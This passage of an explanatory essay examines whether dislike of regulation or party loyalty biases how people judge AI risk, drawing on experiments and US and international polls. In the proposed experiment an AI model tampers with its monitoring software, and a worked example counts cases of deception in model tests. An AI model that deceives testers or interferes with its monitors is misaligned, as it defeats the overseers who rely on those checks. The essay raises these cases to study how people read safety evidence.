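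*When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) is more critical of the scientists themselves. Roger Pielke, an environmental scientist, discusses a 2003 paper arguing that the climate of the twentieth century was unexceptional over the past thousand years. He says many scientists' verdicts on the paper's quality perfectly matched their public positions on the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. An editor who published a version of the paper admitted, "I'm following my political agenda—a bit, anyway". Scientists who take a public position on a treaty are probably more partisan than most, and some may have opposed Kyoto because they already doubted that the warming was unusual. Still, a perfect match is hard to explain if they were all judging only the paper's methods.

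Pielke rejects what he calls the linear model, in which scientists first establish the facts and policy then follows from them. His counterexample is the quarrel over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners said. Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science of forests but agreed on forest policy, while on climate change they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol. The Engagious participants who wanted AI rules without fearing a catastrophe resemble the people in the forest dispute.

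Pielke uses the term "stealth issue advocacy", which he takes from Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency, for scientists pursuing a political goal while appearing to discuss only science. Herd's post is a mild case. It says little about policy, but when a commenter argued that nobody knows how large the danger is, Herd replied that in that case slowing down seems obviously correct from the public's point of view. He had not pressed the point "lest it motivate people against the whole topic at hand". He may have been right about how readers would react, but not pressing it gave them less chance to take his politics into account.

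Unlike in Pielke's cases, much of the advocacy in the AI debate is open. Coxon resigned in public, Amodei publishes his proposals, and Andreessen's firm announces that it stands up for builders. The bigger difference is that companies with a stake in the policy own much of the best evidence about AI. A climate scientist who distrusted the 2003 paper could examine other records of past temperatures, but an outside researcher often can't examine an unreleased model.

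Pielke would like more scientists to act as what he later called honest brokers, who widen the range of policy options instead of arguing for one. He also credits the scientists who invented substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals with giving industry a reason to accept regulation. Better methods of controlling AI might likewise make rules cheaper to follow and give people less reason to deny the danger. But a refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, whereas some of the companies racing to build superintelligence want the same capabilities that worry their critics.

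## Does disliking regulation change how people read evidence?

If solution aversion is real, changing only the proposed remedy for a danger should change how strongly people believe in the danger. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, then at Duke University's business school, tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) with four studies, three about the environment and one about crime. They named the effect, but Campbell told a reporter that the term put a label and a framework around something earlier research on motivated reasoning had already suggested, according to Physics Today's *journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science*.

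### Changing only the remedy

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, along with a policy for dealing with the problem. Some read about a tax on carbon emissions or another form of government regulation, and others read about a free-market policy, such as innovative green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* reports that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about a free-market policy. Democrats gave much the same answers whichever policy they read about.

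Another experiment, on air pollution that harms the lungs, had a similar result. The remaining environmental study was correlational, so it could show only that people who disliked the remedies also tended to doubt the science. Campbell and Kay concluded that Republicans' doubts about environmental science "may be partly attributable" to a clash between their values and the best-known remedies.

In the crime experiment, participants read about violent home break-ins, along with a proposal either to loosen gun laws or to tighten them. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposal was to loosen the laws. This suggests that solution aversion isn't limited to people who dislike regulation. In the AI debate, a libertarian might doubt that AI could escape human control when the proposed remedy is a federal licence. Someone who distrusts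 large technology companies might doubt the same danger when the proposed remedy is an antitrust exemption that lets those companies slow down together.

The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. An even split by party and remedy would put only 30 to 47 people in each group. At that size, the 33-point gap among Republicans has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. A direct replication of the climate experiment is hard to find, so the figures of 22% and 55% are better evidence that the remedy had an effect than of how large the effect was.

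### What a remedy tells the reader

Each Republican read about a randomly chosen policy, so the two groups should have started with about the same beliefs about the climate. Different priors therefore can't explain why one group accepted the forecast more often than the other. But someone who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may guess that campaigners for the tax produced it, and may trust it less for that reason, so Druckman and McGrath's point about trust in sources applies here too.

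Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much such a guess could affect belief in the forecast. Suppose that, before reading anything, a typical Republican gives the forecast a 25% chance of being right and a typical Democrat gives it 90%. Suppose also that both think people who want a new tax are quick to predict disaster, so they give the forecast a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 when it comes with the tax, but 4 when it comes with green technology.

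| | Belief beforehand | After reading it with a tax | After reading it with green technology | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 25% | 33% | 57% | 24 points |
| Democrat | 90% | 93% | 97% | 4 points |

These imaginary readers produce roughly the pattern that Campbell and Kay found, although neither wants the forecast to be true or false. The Democrat hardly reacts to the remedy because she was nearly certain already. So different prior beliefs could explain why the remedy affected one party and not the other, even though they can't explain the gap among Republicans. Prior beliefs could also explain the result of the crime experiment, in which supporters of gun control may have guessed that the gun lobby was behind the figures on break-ins.

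Some participants may also have answered strategically. A Republican who privately thinks temperatures will rise may still say they won't if he expects the pollster to use a "yes" to argue for a tax.

Source clues are probably not the whole explanation, because readers would have to react strongly to a single hint to produce a 33-point gap. But we can't tell from Campbell and Kay's design how much of the gap those clues explain. This problem is worse in the AI debate, because the people who describe the danger are often the same people who propose the law. A reader who gives Amodei's warnings less weight because he also wants new rules might dislike the rules, or might just be less trusting of any speaker with a stake in the issue.

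### Problems with a right answer

Researchers can get around part of this difficulty by giving people a calculation, since the answer is the same whoever supplied the numbers. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave 1,111 people a small table of results. One version showed how many people's rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Another covered crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. To find the right answer, participants had to compare proportions, which many people don't think to do.

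People made more mistakes when the table was about guns, particularly if the right answer went against their politics. Conservatives were better at seeing that a ban had increased crime, and liberals were better at seeing that it had reduced crime. The experiment became famous for finding that the most numerate participants, those most skilled with numbers, were the most polarised on the gun problem. Kahan and colleagues thought that numerate people did the arithmetic only when the quick, wrong answer didn't suit them.

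The bias towards welcome answers has held up better than the finding about numeracy. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman found motivated reasoning overall but no sign that it was stronger in numerate people. Kahan complained to them in August 2017 that calling this a failure to replicate was misleading. In emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he pointed out that their sample differed from his in size and in its range of numeracy and ideology. His objection is reasonable, because a study with few highly numerate people provides little evidence about them.

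This problem is much smaller in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large sample chosen to represent the American population and tested five contentious issues. Participants read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. But numerate people were more accurate than others whether or not the result suited their politics. This weighs against the idea that skill mainly helps people to rationalise, at least when the evidence is a table with a correct reading. An AI researcher's skill with statistics should make her reading of a test result more reliable, though it may not make her impartial.

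The bias doesn't appear on every political subject, either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on problems of this kind about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Republicans and Democrats did about equally well on all four topics, although few subjects had divided the parties more bitterly.

The size of the bias seems to depend a good deal on how hard the calculation is. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave participants a problem about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. Participants tended to get it right when the right answer suited their ideology. They then saw the same problem again with some help. In one experiment, with 974 people living in Britain, an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced the bias only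 slightly. In the other, adding percentages to the problem's table reduced it substantially.

One interpretation is that people who find a sum too much trouble fall back on what they already believe. This would be laziness more than wishful thinking, and it would explain why doing the first step for them helps so much. It doesn't fit everything, though. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and others, who made the right answer more obvious by choosing more lopsided numbers. People solved the easier problems more often, but nearly as much of the bias remained. (They still had to work out the proportions for themselves.)

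Forecasts leave even more room for interpretation than tables. Gustafsson and colleagues also describe a study by Dieckmann and others in which participants read that a law allowing people to carry concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were at least as likely as the lower ones, while people who liked guns less tended to think the lower numbers were more likely. A graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely substantially reduced this difference. Published estimates of the danger from AI are often ranges, such as Hinton's 10% to 50%, and seldom include a graph showing which values are most likely.

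The way a lab presents its results could affect how much bias influences people's reading of them. Suppose a lab finds 30 cases of deception in 400 tests of a new model and 20 cases in 200 tests of an old one. A reader who is worried about AI may notice that the new model had more cases, while an unworried reader may notice that it was tested twice as much. If the lab prints the rates, 7.5% for the new model and 10% for the old one, neither reader has to calculate them.

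### The German experiments on AI

The closest test of whether views on AI regulation bias how people read evidence comes from Germany. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) adapted the table problem for two preregistered online experiments. The first had 1,692 participants and used a table showing how satisfied parking permit applicants were with the way their town had handled their application.

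| Who handled the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants did not see the last column. The AI did better, but anyone who looked only at the number of satisfied people would have chosen the clerks, who had dealt with more applications. Some participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better. Others saw the numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". These neutral labels gave people no reason to prefer either answer, so the control groups showed how well people could do the sum when AI wasn't involved.

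The second experiment had 2,464 participants and two more problems. One compared ordinary cars, which had completed 223 test drives without a dangerous fault and 75 with one, with self-driving cars, which had completed 107 without and 21 with. The other compared psychiatric experts with an AI program at predicting which prisoners would not commit another serious crime after early release. Again, some participants saw the results the other way round. (Hemesath and Tepe also tried a problem about detecting tumours, but they had mixed up some of the labels and had to throw it out.)

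Before seeing any tables, participants answered questions about their attitude to AI, such as whether they found it exciting or sinister, and about how far the government should regulate it. Hemesath and Tepe then worked out how welcome the right answer would be to each person. For someone who liked AI, a table was welcome if AI did better than the clerks and unwelcome if it did worse.

| Problem | Effect of attitude to AI, compared with neutral labels | Effect of views on regulation, compared with neutral labels |
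|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | About 20 points more likely to be right if the answer was very welcome, and over 20 points less likely if it was very unwelcome | No clear effect |
| Self-driving cars | Similarly strong | Slight and doubtful |
| Predicting reoffending | Less likely to be right if the answer was unwelcome, but no clear gain if it was welcome | Up to 15 points less likely to be right if the answer was unwelcome, but no clear gain if it was welcome |

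General feelings about AI therefore biased people's answers on all three problems, while views on regulation clearly did so on only one. The effect for self-driving cars is doubtful because views on regulation were also slightly related to answers among people who saw neutral labels, which gave them nothing to welcome or regret. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that predicting reoffending may be different because people already have political opinions about public safety and justice.

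This result is only weak evidence against the theory that dislike of regulation makes people dismiss AI risk, because the study measured views on regulation poorly. Hemesath and Tepe asked participants how far they agreed with several statements, for instance that companies making AI should be able to operate without restriction and that the government should make sure AI benefits everybody. They planned to combine the answers into one score. To check whether such a score makes sense, researchers use a statistic called alpha, which approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement reliably agree with the others that should go with it. The questions on attitudes to AI had alphas of 0.94 and 0.88, but those on regulation had an alpha of 0.34, too low to treat the answers as a measure of a single attitude.

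Hemesath and Tepe therefore kept only one statement, that the government should regulate AI more strictly. A single statement is a noisy measure, because people may tick "agree" instead of "strongly agree" for no particular reason, and noise makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. It also groups together people who want strict rules because they fear losing their jobs, people who fear fraud, and people who favor regulation on principle.

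Hemesath and Tepe repeated the analysis with another of the statements, that each person should be responsible for judging AI's benefits and drawbacks. The effects pointed the same way but were significantly stronger. On the reoffending problem, people who strongly agreed with this statement were better at seeing when the AI had done better and worse at seeing when the experts had. They are probably the closest in the study to people who dislike regulation. But relying on whichever question gives the stronger result would be risky, and believing in personal responsibility is not quite the same as opposing laws.

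The main analysis also pools both sides. The loss of up to 15 points comes from combining people who wanted stricter rules and saw the AI win with people who didn't want them and saw the humans win. The figure therefore doesn't prove that either opponents or supporters of regulation, taken separately, are biased.

A deeper problem is separating what people wanted from what they expected. The questions about attitudes to AI covered whether it is useful and whether it makes mistakes, as well as how people felt about it. Someone who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes will expect clerks to do better, and if she can't do the sum she may choose the answer she expects. Many people evidently couldn't do it, since only 52% got the parking problem right and guessing would give 50%. The results with neutral labels show that people who like AI are not simply better or worse at arithmetic, but they don't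 show whether people chose the answer they hoped for or the one they expected. Hemesath and Tepe suggest a further experiment in which some people would believe that the figures came from an independent scientific body and others that they came from a partisan think tank.

Wanting regulation and disliking AI were also fairly separate. The correlation between negative attitudes to AI and wanting stricter rules was 0.31, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

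The most important limitation for studying solution aversion is that none of the tables proposed a remedy. Participants who opposed AI rules had to infer that a good result for the clerks might be an argument for such rules, and they may well not have bothered when the subject was parking permits. In Campbell and Kay's work, participants read about the unwelcome policy directly. The German results are good evidence that people's feelings about AI affect how they read its performance, but they are only a weak test of whether disliking a law makes people doubt a danger.

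### Reading in order to argue

The people in all these experiments only had to read and answer questions. Commentators and campaigners read partly to find material for an argument, which may bias them more than belonging to a party does. Little and Nunnari (2025) compared these two influences in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, using two preregistered experiments with about 1,500 Americans each.

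Their method depends on a simple property of Bayes' rule. Suppose a voter is deciding whether to support a ballot measure, and learns that her party has endorsed it and also hears a reason to vote against it. Her final odds should be

prior odds × ratio for the endorsement × ratio for the reason

and multiplication gives the same result in any order. If she starts at even odds, gives the endorsement a ratio of 3 and gives the reason a ratio of one half, she ends up at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. But suppose she dismisses reasons that go against her party. If she hears about the endorsement first, she'll throw out the reason and end up at 3 to 1, or 75%. If she hears the reason first, she doesn't yet know that it's unwelcome, so she takes it in and ends up at 60%. A difference between the two orders is therefore a sign of motivated reasoning, provided people don't go back and throw out what they have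 already accepted.

This avoids the problem of source clues, because a fair-minded reader can treat an endorsement as informative and still reach the same conclusion regardless of the order in which the information appears. It also works with real political arguments, for which nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio.

For the experiment on parties, Little and Nunnari picked six real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. They could then truthfully show some participants two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the measure, either before or after seeing who supported it.

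People were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a measure if their own party's politicians supported it and the other party's opposed it. Reading a reason in favour instead of one against made a difference of only 5 or 6 points. People also rated reasons that agreed with their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Those who followed their party seem to have been treating its position as information, although many researchers would have taken these results as evidence of motivated reasoning. Seeing the endorsement first changed its effect by less than a point, in the opposite direction from the one motivated reasoning would predict, and the data were precise enough to rule out an effect in the predicted direction of much more than a point.

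Little and Nunnari left the parties out of their experiment on arguing. They told each participant to write an argument for or against a measure and offered a bonus if it was more persuasive than someone else's. Some participants learned which side they would argue before they read four short pieces of information about the measure, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued in favour ended up 7.1 points more likely to vote for the measure than people who argued against it. Among those who knew in advance, the difference was 4.7 points bigger, at nearly 12 points.

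The 7.1 points may come largely from writing the argument, since anyone who spends time thinking of reasons for a view may find some of them convincing. The extra 4.7 points are better evidence of motivated reasoning, because everyone eventually had the same kind of information and the same task, and people differed only in whether they knew their side while reading.

Little and Nunnari then looked for the source of the difference, using analyses they had not planned in detail beforehand. Participants had given their opinion after each piece of information. As they read, those who knew they would argue for the measure moved about 2 points towards it compared with those who knew they would argue against it, about half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use a helpful fact in their argument if they had known it would be helpful when they read it, though they didn't remember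 such facts noticeably better. The effect didn't vary much with party, strength of party attachment or prior opinion, so Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than the person.

Some of the people who accuse each other of bias over AI know which side they'll take before they read the evidence. They include a safety campaigner who has agreed to discuss a lab's new report on television, an analyst at a think tank that opposes AI bills, and a company's head of policy. Knowing their side in advance can affect what they notice, even if they aren't especially partisan or dishonest. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians, activists and other people who argue a lot may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, whom researchers have studied much more.

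Little and Nunnari haven't tested whether this holds for public commentators, who may respond differently. Participants in the experiment argued for positions they had not chosen, on measures that most of them had probably never thought about. Commentators choose their side, often because they already believe in it, and have public reputations to protect, which gives them a stronger motive to favour it than a small bonus would. But they also know the subject better, and an obvious mistake can damage their reputation. Little and Nunnari note that earlier experiments, including some at two international debating competitions, also moved people's beliefs towards a randomly assigned side. Debaters are practised at arguing, so such experience evidently doesn't always prevent the effect.

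The order test also misses bias that is already in a person's prior. His wishes may have shaped that prior long before the experiment, without affecting how he treats new evidence. Little and Nunnari say this is nearly impossible to detect with any design, because he will respond to each new fact just as someone who came to the same prior honestly would. They consider this bias less harmful in the long run, since enough evidence should eventually bring people with different priors to the same conclusion. That is less reassuring for loss of control over AI, because decisive evidence may come only when the disaster happens.

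Given their results, someone who has to comment on a safety report could read it before deciding what to say, or draft the opposing case first. Little and Nunnari think that asking people to argue against their own beliefs, not just listen to such arguments, might reduce polarisation.

### An experiment on AI risk

None of these researchers asked about loss of control of AI or recruited people who argue about AI for a living. Campbell and Kay varied the remedy but studied climate change and crime, while Hemesath and Tepe studied AI without offering a remedy. Researchers could fill much of the gap by combining Campbell and Kay's idea with Little and Nunnari's.

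Everyone in such an experiment would read the same true account of an AI safety finding, for example that a model tampered with its monitoring software in 12% of test runs. The account would name the laboratory and give the result as a percentage, so that participants didn't have to do any arithmetic. Each participant would also read about one possible response. The researchers would explain that they had picked it at random from a list of real proposals and that the laboratory had no part in it. This should stop participants from treating the response as a clue to who was behind the finding.

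The list should include remedies that different groups dislike. A government licence for powerful models would test people who object to regulation. An antitrust exemption letting the leading companies slow down together would test people who object to the companies. Making developers liable for damage, or paying for better defences, might bother hardly anybody. Half the participants would read about the remedy before the finding, and the other half after it.

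The researchers would ask participants to estimate the chance of losing control of AI before and after reading the material, and to rate the test's methods. They could also offer a bonus for correctly predicting whether another team would get a similar result if it repeated the test. Someone who called the finding worthless only to avoid helping the case for a law would then lose money by sticking to that answer.

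To avoid the weakness in the German study, researchers should measure dislike of regulation with several questions whose answers correlate. Ideally, they would ask these questions some weeks before showing people the evidence, and about the regulation of banks, food and housing, so that people's opinions of AI don't affect their answers.

| What people who dislike regulation do | What it would suggest |
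|---|---|
| They believe the finding equally whichever remedy they read about | The remedy did not affect how they judged this evidence |
| They believe it less with a licence, by the same amount in either order | They may be answering strategically, taking the remedy as information despite the instructions, or going back to find fault with what they had accepted |
| They believe it less with a licence, and the effect is larger when they read about the licence first | Their dislike of the remedy is affecting how they take in the evidence |

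The same experiment should include a reassuring finding, such as a model never tampering with its monitor in a thousand runs, and a proposal to scrap a testing requirement. If participants concerned about AI risk found more fault with the test when they read the proposal first, they would be showing the bias they suspect in sceptics. People from both camps could agree beforehand on which findings and remedies to use, so that neither could later complain that the material favoured the other.

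Such a study would need many more people than Campbell and Kay had. The researchers would need about 400 opponents of regulation in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two remedies on a yes-or-no question. They would need about 800 in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 altogether, to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would reduce these numbers somewhat.

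Researchers could not recruit 3,000 think-tank analysts, campaigners and technology columnists who work on AI and dislike regulation. A smaller sample would be enough if each person judged a dozen findings paired with different remedies, because researchers could then compare each person's answers across findings. But professionals would soon guess the experiment's purpose and take care to look consistent. It might work better to ask them for something they already do, such as writing a short comment on a new report. Researchers could tell some of them before they read the report, and others only afterwards, that they would have to argue for or against a particular law.

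## Do beliefs about AI risk follow party loyalty?

Most people never read an AI safety report, and may instead take their opinion of AI from politicians they trust, which researchers call following a party cue. If so, Republicans and Democrats should hold similar views on AI while their leaders say little about it, and move apart once their leaders take opposite sides.

AI is a good test of whether beliefs follow party loyalty because the parties took sides late. President Trump embraced the technology when he returned to office in 2025, but the parties split most sharply in September 2026, when leading Democrats called for AI laws and Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

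### Before September 2026

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

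Republicans' greater early concern fits poorly with the theory that people dismiss AI's dangers because they dislike regulation, since Republicans generally like regulation less. The pattern fits party loyalty a little better, because Republicans were the more worried party under a Democratic president and stopped being so under a Republican one. But few politicians were arguing about AI in 2021. The question is also very broad, and someone who worries about fake videos gives the same answer as someone who worries about losing control of AI.

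In October 2025, nine months into Trump's second term, Republicans and Democrats still agreed about the risk of AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin-Madison and found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Republicans were also about as likely as Democrats to choose one of the two highest ratings (47% and 49%).

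The best evidence from 2026 comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. Each round included about 1,300 adults, and 1,241 took part in both.

| | Democrats, Feb.–March | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, Feb.–March | Republicans, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
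| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |

The parties moved in the same direction on all three questions. The gap between them shrank by two or three points, which could easily be chance. The large rise in opposition to data centres shows that opinion can change quickly in both parties at once.

In the spring, the survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump. Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. The party gap was 65 points on this question, which named two politicians, compared with 24 points on whether the government had done enough. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing", which isn't true of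 either question. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues on which the survey compared Harris with Trump, but the gap on lowering drug prices was only a point larger. People who dislike Harris probably think she would do worse at almost anything, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think about AI.

Opinions differed more by what people expected from AI than by party. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. However, that 40-point difference compares the two ends of a scale, and only 84 people were at the positive end.

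Party cues were still weak that summer. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### After the leaders took sides

On 16 September, two days after Trump called the danger a hoax, Politico published a poll of more than 2,000 adults. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70% of 2024 Harris voters and 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The 17% who were "almost certain" it could were evenly split between the two groups. Some respondents probably answered before Trump's post.

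*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said they prioritised safety over innovation in AI. Trump's supporters evidently hadn't adopted his view quickly, though they'd had only a day or two to do so and many may not have heard it.

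The clearest sign that the parties are moving apart comes from two polls on the speed of AI development. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and the figures were 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The gap had grown from 5 points to 22. Most of the change was among Republicans, whose leader had just come out against slowing down, as one would expect if people were following party cues.

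But the two pollsters used different samples and worded their questions differently. AP-NORC asked about AI development in the United States, which may have reminded some people of competition with China. A single pollster asking the same question in May and September would have provided much better evidence.

Even if the change is real, it may not be a change in beliefs about danger. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Some Republicans may have decided that slowing down is too risky for America while remaining as worried about AI as they were in May.

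### Danger, trust and the race with China

Someone who says AI is moving too fast may fear the technology, distrust the companies, distrust the government or doubt that China is much of a threat. The parties differ more on some of these than on others.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares how much each party trusted the government and companies on AI in 2024 and in February 2026. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, with Trump in office, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. In 2024, about 60% of each party also doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but in 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did.

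The table compares these answers with those on danger and speed. Politico's figures are for Harris and Trump voters, and the others are for Democrats and Republicans.

| What people said | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, reported by Landymore, September 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
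| Little or no confidence in companies | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government as regulator | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Development should pause | Politico, reported by Landymore, September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The parties differ least on whether AI is dangerous, although their 10-point gap on the risk of AI destroying humanity is not much smaller than their gaps on trust.

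The parties switched positions on trust in regulators. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats in 2024, and Democrats were 13 points more doubtful than Republicans in 2026. Partisanship alone may not explain the switch, because the regulators had changed too. A Democrat who wants strict AI rules has good reason to expect fewer of them from Trump than from Biden. Democrats also don't distrust all regulators. In Pew's 2025 survey, Tech Brew reports, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the EU.

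Axios reports a similar split in its annual Harris poll on corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's party gap in 2026 was only 1 point, even though the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The small gap could mean that Republicans don't simply adopt Trump's grudges. It could also be a result of party loyalty. If Republicans now think better of AI companies in general, Anthropic might have had a gap like OpenAI's without the quarrel.

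*Willingness to slow down.* In the Politico poll, 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that people were split on whether to slow down if America might fall behind, and that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. A Fox News poll in December 2025 had seemed to find much more agreement. About 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most people in both parties chose caution, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed. The wording probably explains some of the difference between the polls, because being careful sounds more attractive than falling behind.

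People can oppose a pause and still believe AI is dangerous. Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity and 44% wanted a pause, so at least 16% saw that chance without wanting a pause. The same subtraction gives at least 12% for Harris voters. Solution aversion evidently hasn't stopped these people from believing in the danger. They may think that China would build the same technology anyway, or that a moderate chance of disaster is worth taking.

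Milder remedies are much less divisive. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Even if all of those opponents were Republicans, they would be a minority of the party.

In September, neither party had a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

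### Politics and AI in other countries

In Germany, political preference seems to affect opinions about AI laws but to have almost nothing to do with fear of losing control of AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023. Their network links two answers if one helps to predict the other after accounting for the rest of the survey. By their measure, whether people planned to vote left, right or otherwise explained 13.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements on AI and 0.0% in fear that AI would become uncontrollable.

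Left-wing voters were only slightly more likely than right-wing voters to want legal requirements for AI (94% compared with 88%). Fear of AI was a better predictor than political leaning of whether people wanted stricter rules. Among those who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% said the EU's planned rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

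Cremaschi and colleagues then built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, including those who saw it as both in each network. Voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements only in the risk network, which they describe as more "politically activated". Perhaps people start to care who should solve a problem, and how, once they believe there is one. But each network used only part of the sample, so a link could be missing because there were too few people to detect it. Cremaschi and colleagues also assumed from the start that opinions about AI do not influence voting intention, so they could not have found that people choose a party because of AI.

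Perceived risk also mattered more than ideology in a much larger experiment. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to compare pairs of imaginary AI regulations (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each regulation was meant to promote safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

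People in Lundgren and Tallberg's study were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it promoted safety. Those who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, but left-wing and right-wing people made similar choices. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that the left would favour government-made rules more than the right would, but they found no such difference. They should have found one if a general dislike of government shaped people's views on AI.

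Lundgren and Tallberg's result doesn't rule out party loyalty. They measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and did not use party membership. A Republican could follow Trump on AI whatever she thinks about public ownership. They also combined all seven countries when comparing left with right, which could hide a division that exists only in America.

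A study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein and four colleagues found more division. They asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). They then sorted people statistically by patterns in their answers, without using their party, age or income. The four resulting groups ranged from people who expected AI to help workers and consumers to people who expected it to replace workers and harm consumers. The optimists favoured retraining and education, while those who felt threatened favoured heavy regulation or bans to protect existing jobs. These beliefs correlated with people's politics, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

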